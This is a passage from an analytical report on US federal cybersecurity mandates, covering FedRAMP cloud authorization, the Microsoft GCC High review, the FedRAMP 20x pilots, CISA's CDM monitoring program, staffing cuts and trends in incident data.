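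One argument for the deadline is that it made agencies give the work priority. Connelly said pressure from the top set this effort apart, with the national security adviser's team talking to senior officials at other agencies. Agencies had to name a person in charge, write a plan and estimate its cost. Most of the large ones reported progress on phishing-resistant login. The deadline probably contributed to that progress, but it is hard to tell how much because Executive Order 14028 and new money came at about the same time.

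The budget figures are also weak evidence of how much the deadline added to security spending. A former federal security chief put the fiscal 2024 request for zero trust at about $12 billion, but the president's budget a year earlier included only $10.9 billion for all civilian cybersecurity. Much of the $12 billion was therefore probably existing security spending under a new label, though relabeled money can still go to better uses.

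Connelly suggested a more direct test, in which a friendly team of attackers spends a week inside an agency's network trying to reach its sign-in service or sensitive data. He works for a company that sells zero trust products, but an agency could run this test whatever products it had bought. The Defense Department had already used such teams, and Sanchez said she would look in the November 2024 plans for evidence that civilian agencies were testing their designs too.

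## FedRAMP and the reuse of one security review

Dozens of agencies may use the same cloud service. Until 2011 each agency vetted it separately, so a company with 20 agency customers could go through 20 reviews of one product. According to ProPublica, agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently.

OMB created FedRAMP so that agencies could share one security review, an approach that GSA calls "do once, use many times". Agencies share the evidence, but an official at each agency still has to decide whether to sign an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people" believed a FedRAMP authorization meant that the whole government had accepted the risk. To end the confusion, FedRAMP now calls its own authorization a "certification".

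### One service through the traditional process

Suppose a company sells software for booking appointments, and a benefits agency wants to use it. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the usual route, which has six main steps:

1. The agency agrees to sponsor the company, and both meet FedRAMP's staff to plan the review.
2. The company writes a security package. The main document is a plan that explains how the service meets each required control.
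3. The company hires an outside assessment firm, which tests the controls and writes a report. The company then lists the weaknesses it still has to fix.
4. The agency reviews the package, has the company correct problems, and signs an authorization. FedRAMP's staff check the assessor's work and list the service as authorized in a public catalog, the FedRAMP Marketplace.
5. A second agency reads the same package and signs its own authorization, without paying for another full assessment.
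6. The company keeps sending security reports, such as the results of scans for software flaws, to every agency that uses the service. Each agency is responsible for reading them.

Companies could also apply to a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA. The board gave priority to services that many agencies already used. Congress replaced it in its 2022 law on FedRAMP. In memorandum M-24-15, issued in July 2024, OMB set a goal of many thousands of authorized services, told FedRAMP to automate more of the work, and said the program "must be capable of conducting rigorous reviews".

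### What a review costs

GAO asked six agencies what they had spent sponsoring services from 2020 to 2022. Five of them gave estimates, covering 59 services.

| Agency | Services with an estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services, headquarters | 16 | $69,000 on average |
| Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
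| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (part of Health and Human Services) | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |

Some of the variation comes from how agencies counted costs. Treasury and Homeland Security included the cost of authorizing their own systems that used the cloud service, while others counted only the time spent on the review. The sixth agency, Labor, did not track its costs.

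Companies usually paid more. Eight gave GAO figures, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. These figures aren't comparable either, because one company's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. Many companies had built their products for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them, for instance by replacing the encryption.

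The first agency to want a service pays for the sponsorship, and the agencies that come later get most of the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Four companies told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor, partly because agencies that wanted their product didn't want the expense of sponsoring it. Some companies may also have assumed that they couldn't win a contract without an existing authorization. Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that they could (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

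Reuse should still save money overall. If five agencies each spent the $380,000 that Veterans Affairs did, they would pay $1.9 million to review one service. With reuse, one agency pays $380,000 and the other four pay only to read the package and make their own decisions. But nobody has published what agencies spend when they reuse a review, so the actual saving is unknown.

GAO recommended in 2024 that OMB have agencies track sponsorship costs consistently, because otherwise nobody could tell whether reforms were reducing them. FedRAMP proposed in January 2026 to collect data on assessment costs, but after reviewing public comments, it announced the next month that it would not go ahead for now (FedRAMP, 2026).

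### Growth, delays and agencies that went around the program

The program grew slowly at first. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had completed reviews of little more than 350 services in 13 years, and that final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Companies and agencies blamed each other, and both blamed FedRAMP. One company told GAO that the joint board had gone several months without answering its requests for an update. Veterans Affairs said companies were slow to send documents.

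Agencies increasingly used the services that FedRAMP authorized. The 24 largest agencies had 390 authorizations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. There were 300 authorized services by then, so each had an average of about five authorizations from large agencies. That is much better than a separate review for every customer, though a few agencies accounted for much of the use. Six had at least 100 authorizations each, and 13 had fewer than 50.

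OMB had required agencies to use FedRAMP since 2011, but nine large agencies reported in early fiscal 2023 that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. One of the nine was GSA, which runs the program. Treasury and Veterans Affairs were not among the nine but told GAO that they had also used such services, either because they needed something specialized or because they had the service before FedRAMP existed. GAO found that OMB had not made sure agencies' reports were complete and accurate.

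The Marketplace has since grown much faster. When FedRAMP sent a test message to every certified service in July 2026, 652 answered and 10 did not (FedRAMP, 2026). That total of 662 is more than twice the number in April 2023.

### Who pays the assessor

The company under review chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor that writes a harsh report delays the client's sale and may lose the client to a competitor. One company told GAO that it had struggled to find an assessor that "aligned with their priorities and budget". The company may have meant a firm that understood its technology, but the remark also shows that companies shop around.

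The sponsoring agency is supposed to check the assessor's work, but it usually sponsors a service because it wants to use it. Once its staff depend on the service, the official who signed the authorization has another reason not to find serious problems. FedRAMP's reviewers are the only people in the process who neither sell the product nor need it, but they answer to officials who want more services in the Marketplace.

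FedRAMP tried to reduce the conflict of interest by encouraging assessors to tell its reviewers privately about concerns they would not put in a report, according to ProPublica. Former staff said this brought out problems the government might otherwise have missed, but admitted that it undermined the idea of an independent assessor. GSA told ProPublica that assessors should record problems as formal findings, and that the system creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards.

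The government could avoid the conflict by paying for the assessments itself, but this would cost far more than it now spends on the program. One company paid its assessor $367,000. At that price, assessing the 118 services FedRAMP authorized in the first ten months of fiscal 2025 would cost about $43 million, compared with FedRAMP's annual budget of $10 million.

### A Microsoft service that reviewers could not vouch for

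ProPublica's investigation of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, shows how these incentives can work together. After an outside assessment, the Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for the final check.

FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They eventually narrowed the request to the email service, but never received the detail they wanted. By October 2023, they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with the company. FedRAMP's interim director then ended the review and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorization.

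The Justice Department took Microsoft's side. By then it had used GCC High for more than three years, and its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, had made the original decision. In 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team. The team reviewed two of the many services in the package and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

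FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions, and warned agencies of unknown risks in a cover report. The team explained in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". Agencies had been free to adopt the product during the review, and many had relied on the Justice Department's signature. Reuse had begun before FedRAMP finished its review, and each new customer made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse.

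Microsoft said it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" and had never received the second team's criticisms. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". He also argued that FedRAMP approves the assessors and should have taken its doubts to them instead of redoing their work. A former reviewer said two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get what they needed from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said FedRAMP had since strengthened its oversight. The Justice Department declined to comment. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and said there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the review.

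ProPublica drew on internal documents and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. The evidence is strong that reviewers could not establish how secure GCC High was, but that does not show it was insecure. The case is unusual because few companies have a product that so many agencies would struggle to give up. A small company with the same gaps in its documents would probably have been turned away.

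Justice Department officials later learned that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to help maintain GCC High, although the department barred foreigners from such work without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that the written security plan in its package did not mention foreign engineers, so an agency that relied on the plan could not have known about them. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

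### FedRAMP 20x and its pilots

GSA announced a new process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. The traditional process is now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of controls. Under Rev5, a company might write a paragraph about how it enforces multifactor login, and an assessor would check it once a year. Under 20x, the company might run a daily program that counts accounts without multifactor login and publishes the result in a file that agency software can read. FedRAMP calls the results that companies must demonstrate "Key Security Indicators". An outside assessor still checks whether the company's tests are sound, ideally by reading the tests' code.

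A company also no longer needs an agency sponsor, because it can apply directly to FedRAMP. This stops agencies from waiting for each other to go first, but it also means that no agency has to study the package closely before others can reuse it.

The first pilot covered low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* (2025) reports 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, more than the old joint board had processed in its last four years. Reviewers finished 13 of them by the end of September, and GAO counts 12 authorizations. The largest group of applicants sold software for managing compliance. These companies are probably much better than most at producing compliance data, so the pilot may have made the process look easier than it will be for others.

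The second pilot tested the approach on moderate-impact services from November 2025 to March 2026. It was open only to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services FedRAMP had prioritized, and a few kinds of compliance tools. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first authorizations on March 6 and six more by late April (FedRAMP, 2026). Companies liked the speed and freedom, but assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

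FedRAMP opened 20x to everyone in the summer of 2026. It also replaced the three impact levels with four certification classes, from a new entry-level Class A to Class D, which corresponds to high impact. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives August 3 as the opening date for Class A applications and August 31 for Classes B and C. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

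Few services have full 20x certification so far. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted seven in Class A and one in Class C, held by the AI search company Perplexity. About 26 other services had pilot certifications in Classes B and C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, and nearly 100 products had started the process. Almost all of the 662 services in the July test must therefore have come through the old route.

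### Whether faster reviews are as good

In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had authorized 118 services since October 2024, compared with an average of fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years. It said a typical review now took less than five weeks.

Very little of this improvement came from 20x, which had produced four authorizations by then. Much of it came from clearing a backlog. FedRAMP had received only 69 new Rev5 packages that fiscal year, so at least 45 of the 118 services must have applied earlier.

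The five weeks also cover only FedRAMP's own review of a service that an agency has already authorized. Before that, the company has to adapt its product, find a sponsor and pay for an assessment. FedRAMP doesn't say whether its older figure of more than a year covered only its own review, so the two may not be comparable. GSA stated a more modest aim for 20x, cutting the time to authorization by up to 50%.

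20x can be very quick for the entry-level class. *Files.com Is Now FedRAMP Certified* (2026) reports that the file-sharing company received its Class A certification 23 days after applications opened. That doesn't show how long a Class C review will take once companies outside the pilots apply in large numbers.

The new method can probably be both faster and safer. A yearly assessment starts going out of date once the assessor leaves, but a daily test can catch a setting that someone changed the night before. Reviewers can also spend less time reading about what a company intends to do. FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the approach improved "confidence and overall security".

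FedRAMP hasn't published a comparison that would support that conclusion, such as a group of services reviewed both ways or a count of break-ins under each process. Automated tests are also likely to miss some problems. In the GCC High case, a test could have confirmed that data was encrypted on every connection Microsoft listed, but not on one that Microsoft had left out. A company that writes its own tests can also, without any dishonesty, test the parts it understands best.

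FedRAMP now has fewer people to catch such gaps. The Trump administration cut its staff to about two dozen, and former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Reviewers first spent 480 hours on GCC High. At that rate, one person would need about 27 years to review 118 services. Most services are much simpler, but a team of this size has to rely heavily on the assessors.

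GSA has also described the program's purpose more narrowly than OMB did. OMB's 2024 memorandum called for an expert program able to "analyze and validate" companies' security claims. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, objected that the public does not expect FedRAMP to be "just a paper-pusher". If GSA's description is right, a quick FedRAMP review does little harm as long as agencies then examine the evidence themselves.

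The 2026 rules loosen some other requirements. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive, and it expects government-approved encryption only for data that is. Companies used to have one hour to report any security incident, but now the deadline depends on the service's class and the incident's severity (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). The new deadlines seem sensible, since a one-hour rule for trivial incidents produces many reports that nobody needs. The encryption change relies on agencies to check whether a service's encryption suits their data.

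### The December 2026 patching deadline

FedRAMP told every certified service to adopt its new, stricter rules for finding, rating and fixing software flaws by December 7, 2026. It had previously planned to give them until June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028. Most Rev5 companies scan their services once a month, which FedRAMP called "insufficient". Under CISA's new patching order, BOD 26-04, agencies have as little as three days to fix a dangerous flaw, but a flaw that appears the day after a monthly scan could go unnoticed for a month.

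A company that misses the date can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, if it follows a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification after that. It also says the final rules kept both dates.

Companies face a stricter test than agencies in one respect, because they must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless evidence shows otherwise. For an unlisted flaw that gives partial control of a public server, that assumption would shorten the deadline in CISA's table from 60 days to 14. But companies can also reduce the danger without fully fixing the flaw, for example by making the affected part unreachable from the internet, which may save them time.

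Coalfire, which sells assessments, says critics worry that companies will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much safer. It is too early to tell whether that will happen. In November, FedRAMP announced that it would use its next contact test to ask companies about their progress, but it does not appear to have published any results.

FedRAMP can punish a company much more easily than CISA can punish an agency. It began its contact tests after urgent messages about compromised Cisco equipment failed to reach many companies. When the providers of ten services did not answer in July 2026, FedRAMP gave them until August 4 to submit a corrective plan or lose their certification the next day. FedRAMP can fairly easily revoke the certification of a product that few agencies use, but the GCC High case suggests that it would find this much harder with a product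 that whole departments depend on.

### Whether agencies read what companies send them

A shared review covers a service as it was at the time of the review. To know whether the service is still secure, an agency has to follow the company's later reports and monitor its own part of the system. GAO's June 2026 audit checked whether agencies did this. GAO left out agencies it had recently examined and randomly chose four others, two with relatively many cloud authorizations and two with fewer. At each, it looked at one ready-made application and one platform on which the agency could build its own software.

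GAO checked each of the eight systems for continuous monitoring, incident response plans, and agreements that set the performance a company must deliver. Agencies had to provide documents as evidence.

| Agency | Monitoring fully done | Incident plans complete | Service agreement complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 2 of 2 systems | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| State | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
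| Veterans Affairs | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Small Business Administration | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The monitoring failures varied. State and the Small Business Administration each had one system for which they couldn't show that they had reviewed the company's reports. Veterans Affairs reviewed the reports for both of its systems but couldn't show that it had collected or checked their activity logs. So agencies had apparently reviewed the company's reports for six of the eight systems, which is better than the overall monitoring score suggests.

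Some of the missing evidence may reflect poor records rather than poor security. State, for example, said a reorganization had moved the responsible teams. But an agency that can't find its own monitoring records would also struggle to use them during a break-in. Transportation's perfect score shows the work is feasible. An earlier GAO audit, in 2023, checked six practices for selected systems at four other agencies, and none of the agencies had fully carried out all six.

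These lapses matter more when agencies share a review. If the original assessor misses a weakness, every agency that reuses the package inherits the mistake. Each agency may also assume that another is looking, so five agencies using a service may not provide five more chances to notice the weakness. The conditions on GCC High also relied on agencies doing their own review. In its cover report, FedRAMP told them to study the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

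Agencies that want to look further may get less help than before. A draft of FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) rules said that agencies generally should not ask companies for information on flaws beyond what the rules require. This spares companies from answering dozens of slightly different questionnaires, duplication that FedRAMP was created to end. It also means that if the standard reports omit something, every customer is likely to miss it.

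Machine-readable reports could let an agency's software alert staff when a company's results get worse, but someone would still have to set up the alerts and respond to them. The Small Business Administration couldn't give GAO even a scan report for either of its two systems.

FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse figures in the Marketplace on July 17, 2026, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). Outsiders will find it harder to see how much agencies rely on each shared review.

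## Central monitoring tools and the cost of compliance

CISA can use network scans as well as documents to find out how well agencies protect their networks. The scans come from Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program that Homeland Security has run since 2012, now through CISA. CDM gives civilian agencies tools to scan their networks and a dashboard to display the results. CISA can view every participating agency's results on a federal dashboard.

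The federal dashboard became more important after the SolarWinds attack, which compromised at least nine agencies. Matt House, who manages CDM, said the attack showed that the government lacked a "common operating picture" for coordinating its response (Starks 2026, *What’s next for CISA's CDM program*).

### One missing patch on its way to the dashboard

Suppose an analyst's laptop has an old web browser with a known flaw. Based on the data flow in GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), CISA would learn about it in four steps:

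1. A scanning tool records the laptop and the software on it. A contractor chosen by CISA and GSA usually installs the tool, though agencies may use their own.
2. The tool sends the record to a collection point, which compares it with what the agency expects to find. The comparison shows that the browser is out of date.
3. The result appears on the agency's dashboard, which should alert staff if the problem is critical.
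4. The federal dashboard queries the agency's dashboard, so CISA and OMB can see how many machines across government still have the flaw.

One of the agency's own technicians has to install the patch, because CISA has no authority to operate inside another agency's systems. A later scan should then show the new version.

This process can be too slow for CISA's 2026 patching order, which gives agencies only three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. If the agency scans its laptops once a week and the results take three days to reach the dashboard, a flaw could go unreported for ten days. Staff can act sooner by searching an existing software list for the vulnerable version, but only if the list is accurate.

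Many agencies' hardware inventories are inaccurate. GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) reports that, at one of the three agencies audited, tools gave about 40% of the hardware at least two identifiers, so the same machine could appear in the inventory twice. Duplicates can greatly inflate apparent coverage. OMB wants agencies to report at least 90% of government-issued equipment through CDM. If an agency has 1,000 devices but CDM covers only 700, and 280 of those appear twice, the dashboard will list 980 devices, and coverage will appear to be 98% when it is 70%.

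### What GAO found at 23 agencies

In June 2025, GAO reported on how well CDM was meeting its four goals. It compared the program's documents with the goals and surveyed the 23 large civilian agencies.

| Goal | GAO's judgment | What agencies told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure to known flaws and unsafe settings | Met | 22 of 23 said CDM helped |
| Improve the response to attacks | Met | 14 of 23 said their response had improved at least somewhat |
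| Give a clearer view of security across government | Partly met | 21 of 23 had not fully put in place the network security and data protection parts |
| Simplify FISMA reporting | Partly met | 4 said CDM automated some of the reporting, but 7 had to correct data by hand |

The two "met" judgments are weaker evidence than they sound, because GAO did not measure whether agencies with more CDM tools had fewer unpatched machines or break-ins. But agencies had little reason to exaggerate the program's benefits, and they complained freely about other parts of it.

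CDM has four parts, covering devices, user accounts, network security and data protection. Agencies made the least progress on the last two, and several said they were waiting for CISA to tell them what to do. CISA agreed to issue strategies by June 30, 2026, and a roadmap by December 31, 14 years after the program began. The delay probably helped slow agencies' work on data protection under OMB's zero trust strategy.

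Data errors also took up staff time. Of the seven agencies that corrected their FISMA data by hand, three had to do it every time they reported and four 20% to 50% of the time. Twenty of the 23 agencies had trouble with data quality or with connecting data from different tools, and 16 had inventory problems such as duplicate devices.

GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for fixing the errors. Homeland Security agreed but argued that maintaining data quality is a daily responsibility with no end date. New errors do need continual attention, but GAO had been reporting the problem since 2020, and CISA could at least set dates for clearing known duplicates.

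### How well CDM supports other mandates

OMB expects agencies to use CDM to carry out other orders, but the results have been mixed. Fifteen of the 23 agencies found it at least somewhat helpful for zero trust, mainly because they need to know what devices and users they have before they can check them. Three said it did not help at all, and five had no opinion.

OMB also told agencies to give CISA access to their attack-detection software so that its analysts could hunt for intruders across government. By March 2025, five of the 23 agencies had fully connected and another five partly. Homeland Security told GAO that CISA could not force the rest to join. An agency can therefore have the software on nearly all its laptops while CISA's analysts can't see what it detects.

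CDM was weakest in the cloud, where five agencies said it did not help them manage their systems at all. The Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT), a think tank, blames the program's age. In *Federal Cybersecurity Has Changed, CDM Must Change with It*, Freedman and Holopainen (2026) write that most large agencies ran a local data center in 2013 but now use at least two or three clouds and several hundred online software subscriptions. They say no single office has a full list of those subscriptions. CISA gave GAO a cloud strategy in May 2025, but the strategy did not specify the money or staff needed to carry it out.

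CISA officials acknowledge some of these problems. Richard Grabowski, CDM's deputy manager, said in September 2026 that "we have to get faster" and that the program needed to stop agencies' data from sitting in separate systems, Starks reported. CISA also has a three-year plan to expand a shared service that analyzes security data for agencies.

### What CDM costs and who pays

GAO put CDM's cost at around $10 billion through 2031, and FedScoop's 2020 figure was $10.9 billion. For fiscal 2026, OMB (2026) released $302.6 million for CDM purchases, which CISA can spend over three years. The administration's 2027 budget request would add $66 million for purchases, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

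These figures leave out much of what agencies spend. Homeland Security pays to install the tools, but large agencies must then pay to run and maintain them. Small agencies that use a shared version of CDM never have to take on those costs.

This arrangement makes it easy for a large agency to start using a tool, but it also creates costs the agency may not have planned for. Fifteen of the 23 agencies told GAO they had trouble with running costs, and 13 said the costs were rising. GAO did not add up what agencies were paying. Some licenses came up for renewal at the wrong point in the budget year, and some budget staff did not understand what the tools did. CISA has been combining licenses to save money and plans to do more of the buying centrally.

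### What civilian agencies spend on security

OMB publishes a yearly total for civilian cybersecurity. The table uses figures from three reports by GovWin, a company that tracks federal contracting: *Civilian Cybersecurity Budgets Slated for Continued Growth in FY 2025* (2024), *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026* and *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

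| Fiscal year | President's request | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.0 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 2026 | $11.7 billion | Above $12.2 billion |
| 2027 | $12.2 billion | Not yet available |

The 2026 estimate is an inference from FedScoop's description of the 2027 request as a small decrease, which implies that the 2026 figure ended up above $12.2 billion, well over what the president had requested for that year. The 2027 request is about 16% of the $75.7 billion the administration wants for all civilian information technology.

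The total covers all cybersecurity work, including work that agencies would do without an order from OMB or CISA, so it can't show what the mandates cost.

### Why the cost of a mandate is hard to find

No audit appears to have worked out the full cost of any single mandate. Only partial figures exist, such as agencies' estimates of what they spent sponsoring cloud services for FedRAMP. Nobody has published how many hours administrators spent changing their Microsoft 365 settings.

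An auditor would have to separate new spending from existing spending that agencies have relabeled. For example, an agency that pays $4 million a year for its login system might replace it with a phishing-resistant one that costs $5 million a year. It could truthfully list $5 million as zero trust spending, although the mandate added only $1 million. The added cost might be even lower if the old system was due for replacement anyway. The $12 billion request for zero trust in fiscal 2024 has the same problem.

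Awards from the Technology Modernization Fund are easier to trace because agencies apply for them project by project. Agencies normally repay at least part of the money. In September 2021, the fund's board awarded about $60 million for zero trust projects at GSA, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management. This was new money for those projects, but only about 0.5% of what civilian agencies now spend on security in a year.

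### Staff losses at agencies and CISA

Agencies also need people to carry out the orders. According to the White House's *Management* (2026), about 300,000 employees left the federal government in 2025, the largest reduction in its history. That figure does not show how many of them worked in security, but inspectors general were reporting trouble hiring and keeping skilled security staff before the cuts.

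The losses at CISA are better documented. It had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count, reported by MeriTalk in June 2026, a fall of about 28%. Most of the departures came early. Geller (2025), in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*, reported that roughly 1,000 people had left by June 2025. The latest count is close to the 2,324 employees that the administration had proposed for fiscal 2026 (Defense One, 2025).

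The administration's 2027 budget would cut nearly 900 more CISA positions, but in June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that he wanted to hire about 600 people. Cybersecurity Dive reported that roughly 250 people had tentative offers by September. Even if CISA hired all 600 and nobody else left, it would have about 300 fewer employees than in January 2025.

Some effects are visible. Axios reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency also ended six free security assessments because of workload. Those assessments served organizations such as utilities, so their loss is weak evidence about CISA's oversight of federal agencies.

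There is much less evidence on that oversight. ICIT argues that staff losses, tight budgets and limits on contracting are affecting CISA's work while it runs CDM. This is plausible because CISA needs staff to fix data errors with agencies and to question what they report. Twelve of the 23 agencies had already told GAO that turnover at CISA or its contractors caused problems, and one said that having to keep training new contractor staff was a burden.

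However, CISA struggled with oversight long before the cuts, and in 2019 it had a backlog of security assessments. The inspector general blamed agencies' failure to meet the Microsoft 365 deadline on CISA's lack of authority.

Rep. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, has praised CISA for "doing more with less", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Five House Democrats asked GAO in August 2026 to study the cuts, writing that "little is known" about their effect on CISA's programs (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). The Democrats' description fits the evidence better, because CISA has issued stricter patching deadlines with fewer people but hasn't thereby shown that it can check whether agencies meet them.

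### Whether unfunded mandates fail

A common explanation for missed deadlines is that agencies get orders without the money to carry them out. The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026) similarly argues that the country has a national cyber strategy but won't pay for it.

The logging order is good evidence for this view, because most large agencies blamed their trouble with it on a lack of money or other resources. Attack-detection software is further evidence, since CISA helped agencies buy it and it spread quickly.

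Cost explains other cases less well. Agencies could comply with CISA's order on Microsoft 365 settings without buying new licenses, yet most still had gaps months after the deadline. Every agency eventually reported carrying out the 2016 order on firewalls and other network devices, although many of the devices needed replacing.

The Small Business Administration met the final logging deadline, but later did badly in its FISMA evaluation and had no scan reports to show GAO for two cloud systems. Money alone is unlikely to explain why an agency did the expensive work on time and then failed to produce routine reports.

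CDM also shows that funding is not always enough. Homeland Security paid the initial cost of the tools, but most large agencies still had not fully adopted the network and data protection parts, and some of them needed instructions more than funding.

But a task that looks cheap may need a lot of staff time. Before blocking outdated logins, for example, an administrator has to find whatever still depends on them. If the only person who can do this is busy with a three-day patching deadline, the change may wait for months even though it is free. Some failures on cheap tasks therefore happen partly because the agency couldn't afford enough staff.

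Lack of money is probably the main obstacle when an order requires storage, new equipment or a larger team. It explains missing records and unchanged settings less well, since managers may not have made anyone responsible for them. Inspectors general also blamed weak management accountability slightly more often than a shortage of resources. A better test would compare agencies that received money for a particular order with similar agencies that did not, but nobody appears to have published one.

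## Whether the mandates made agencies safer

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these mandates reduced the number of successful attacks on agencies. The evidence that they closed openings that attackers use is good for a few of them and much weaker for the rest.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

OMB and CISA usually give every civilian agency the same order on the same day, so the agencies can't be compared with similar ones that didn't get it. The military and intelligence agencies are exempt from CISA's directives, but they face different attackers and publish less about their defenses.

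The alternative is to compare the same agencies before and after an order, but attackers change too. Hackers who broke into CIA systems in November 2026 reportedly used Artex, a Chinese-made platform that uses AI language models to automate several stages of an intrusion (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). If breaches rise as such tools spread, agencies may still be better defended than they would have been without the orders. Orders also tend to follow unusually bad years, as Executive Order 14028 followed SolarWinds, and a better year often follows a bad one even without an order.

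Attackers can also switch to easier targets, such as an agency's contractors, so an agency that secures its own network can still lose its data. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) lists 11 major incidents that agencies reported for that year, at least four of which involved contractors' systems.

The biggest problem is that agencies can only report the break-ins they notice. Suppose an agency halves its break-ins and triples the share it detects:

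| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual break-ins | 200 | 100 |
| Share the agency detects | 20% | 60% |
| Break-ins it reports | 40 | 60 |
| Break-ins it misses | 160 | 40 |

The agency is much safer, but it reports 50% more break-ins. An agency that neglected its monitoring could just as easily report fewer break-ins.

Late detection also causes break-ins to be counted in the wrong year. Intruders had access to sensitive Pentagon personnel records for roughly nine months before anyone noticed, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny*.

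### The yearly incident counts

Agencies must report security incidents to CISA, and OMB publishes the total in its yearly FISMA report. Reported incidents rose from more than 5,500 in fiscal 2006 to more than 16,800 in fiscal 2008, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Information Security Incidents Triple GAO Says Between FY’06 -FY ’08*. By fiscal 2015 the total was 77,183. It fell 60% the next year, to 30,899, mainly because agencies no longer had to report attempted scans of their networks or incidents that didn't involve computers.

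The table combines later figures from GAO and OMB.

| Fiscal year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 35,277 | 31,107 | 28,581 | 30,819 | 32,543 | 30,659, later corrected to 29,319 | 32,211 |

GAO described the trend in incidents from 2017 to 2022 as a slight decline, but incidents increased from 2019 to 2022. OMB reported a 9.9% rise in fiscal 2023, using a corrected figure for 2022. The rise would have been 5.1% from the original figure, which GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* still used in June 2024.

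CISA said it triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review*. That total may include incidents outside the federal government, so it doesn't show that federal incidents fell after 2023.

Agencies mostly attributed the 2023 increase to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked incidents. Some of the data supports this explanation. The number of incidents with an unknown or uncategorized cause fell from 11,144 to 5,687, while reported phishing incidents doubled to 6,198. Agencies would probably have failed to identify some of the new phishing cases in the past. However, inspectors general found that agencies' scores for detecting and analyzing incidents fell over roughly the same period, so better detection may not explain the whole increase.

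Most of the incidents were also not successful attacks. The largest category, with 12,261 incidents, was "improper usage", in which an authorized user broke the agency's rules. Another 3,135 involved lost or stolen equipment. CISA classed more than 98% of all incidents as "baseline", meaning they were unsubstantiated or had no real consequences.

The more serious incidents don't show a clear trend either. The number rated above baseline fell from 492 to 379, but those rated "medium" rose from one to 31. OMB concluded that it couldn't tell from the data whether the overall risk from reported incidents had gone up or down.

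### Four major breaches

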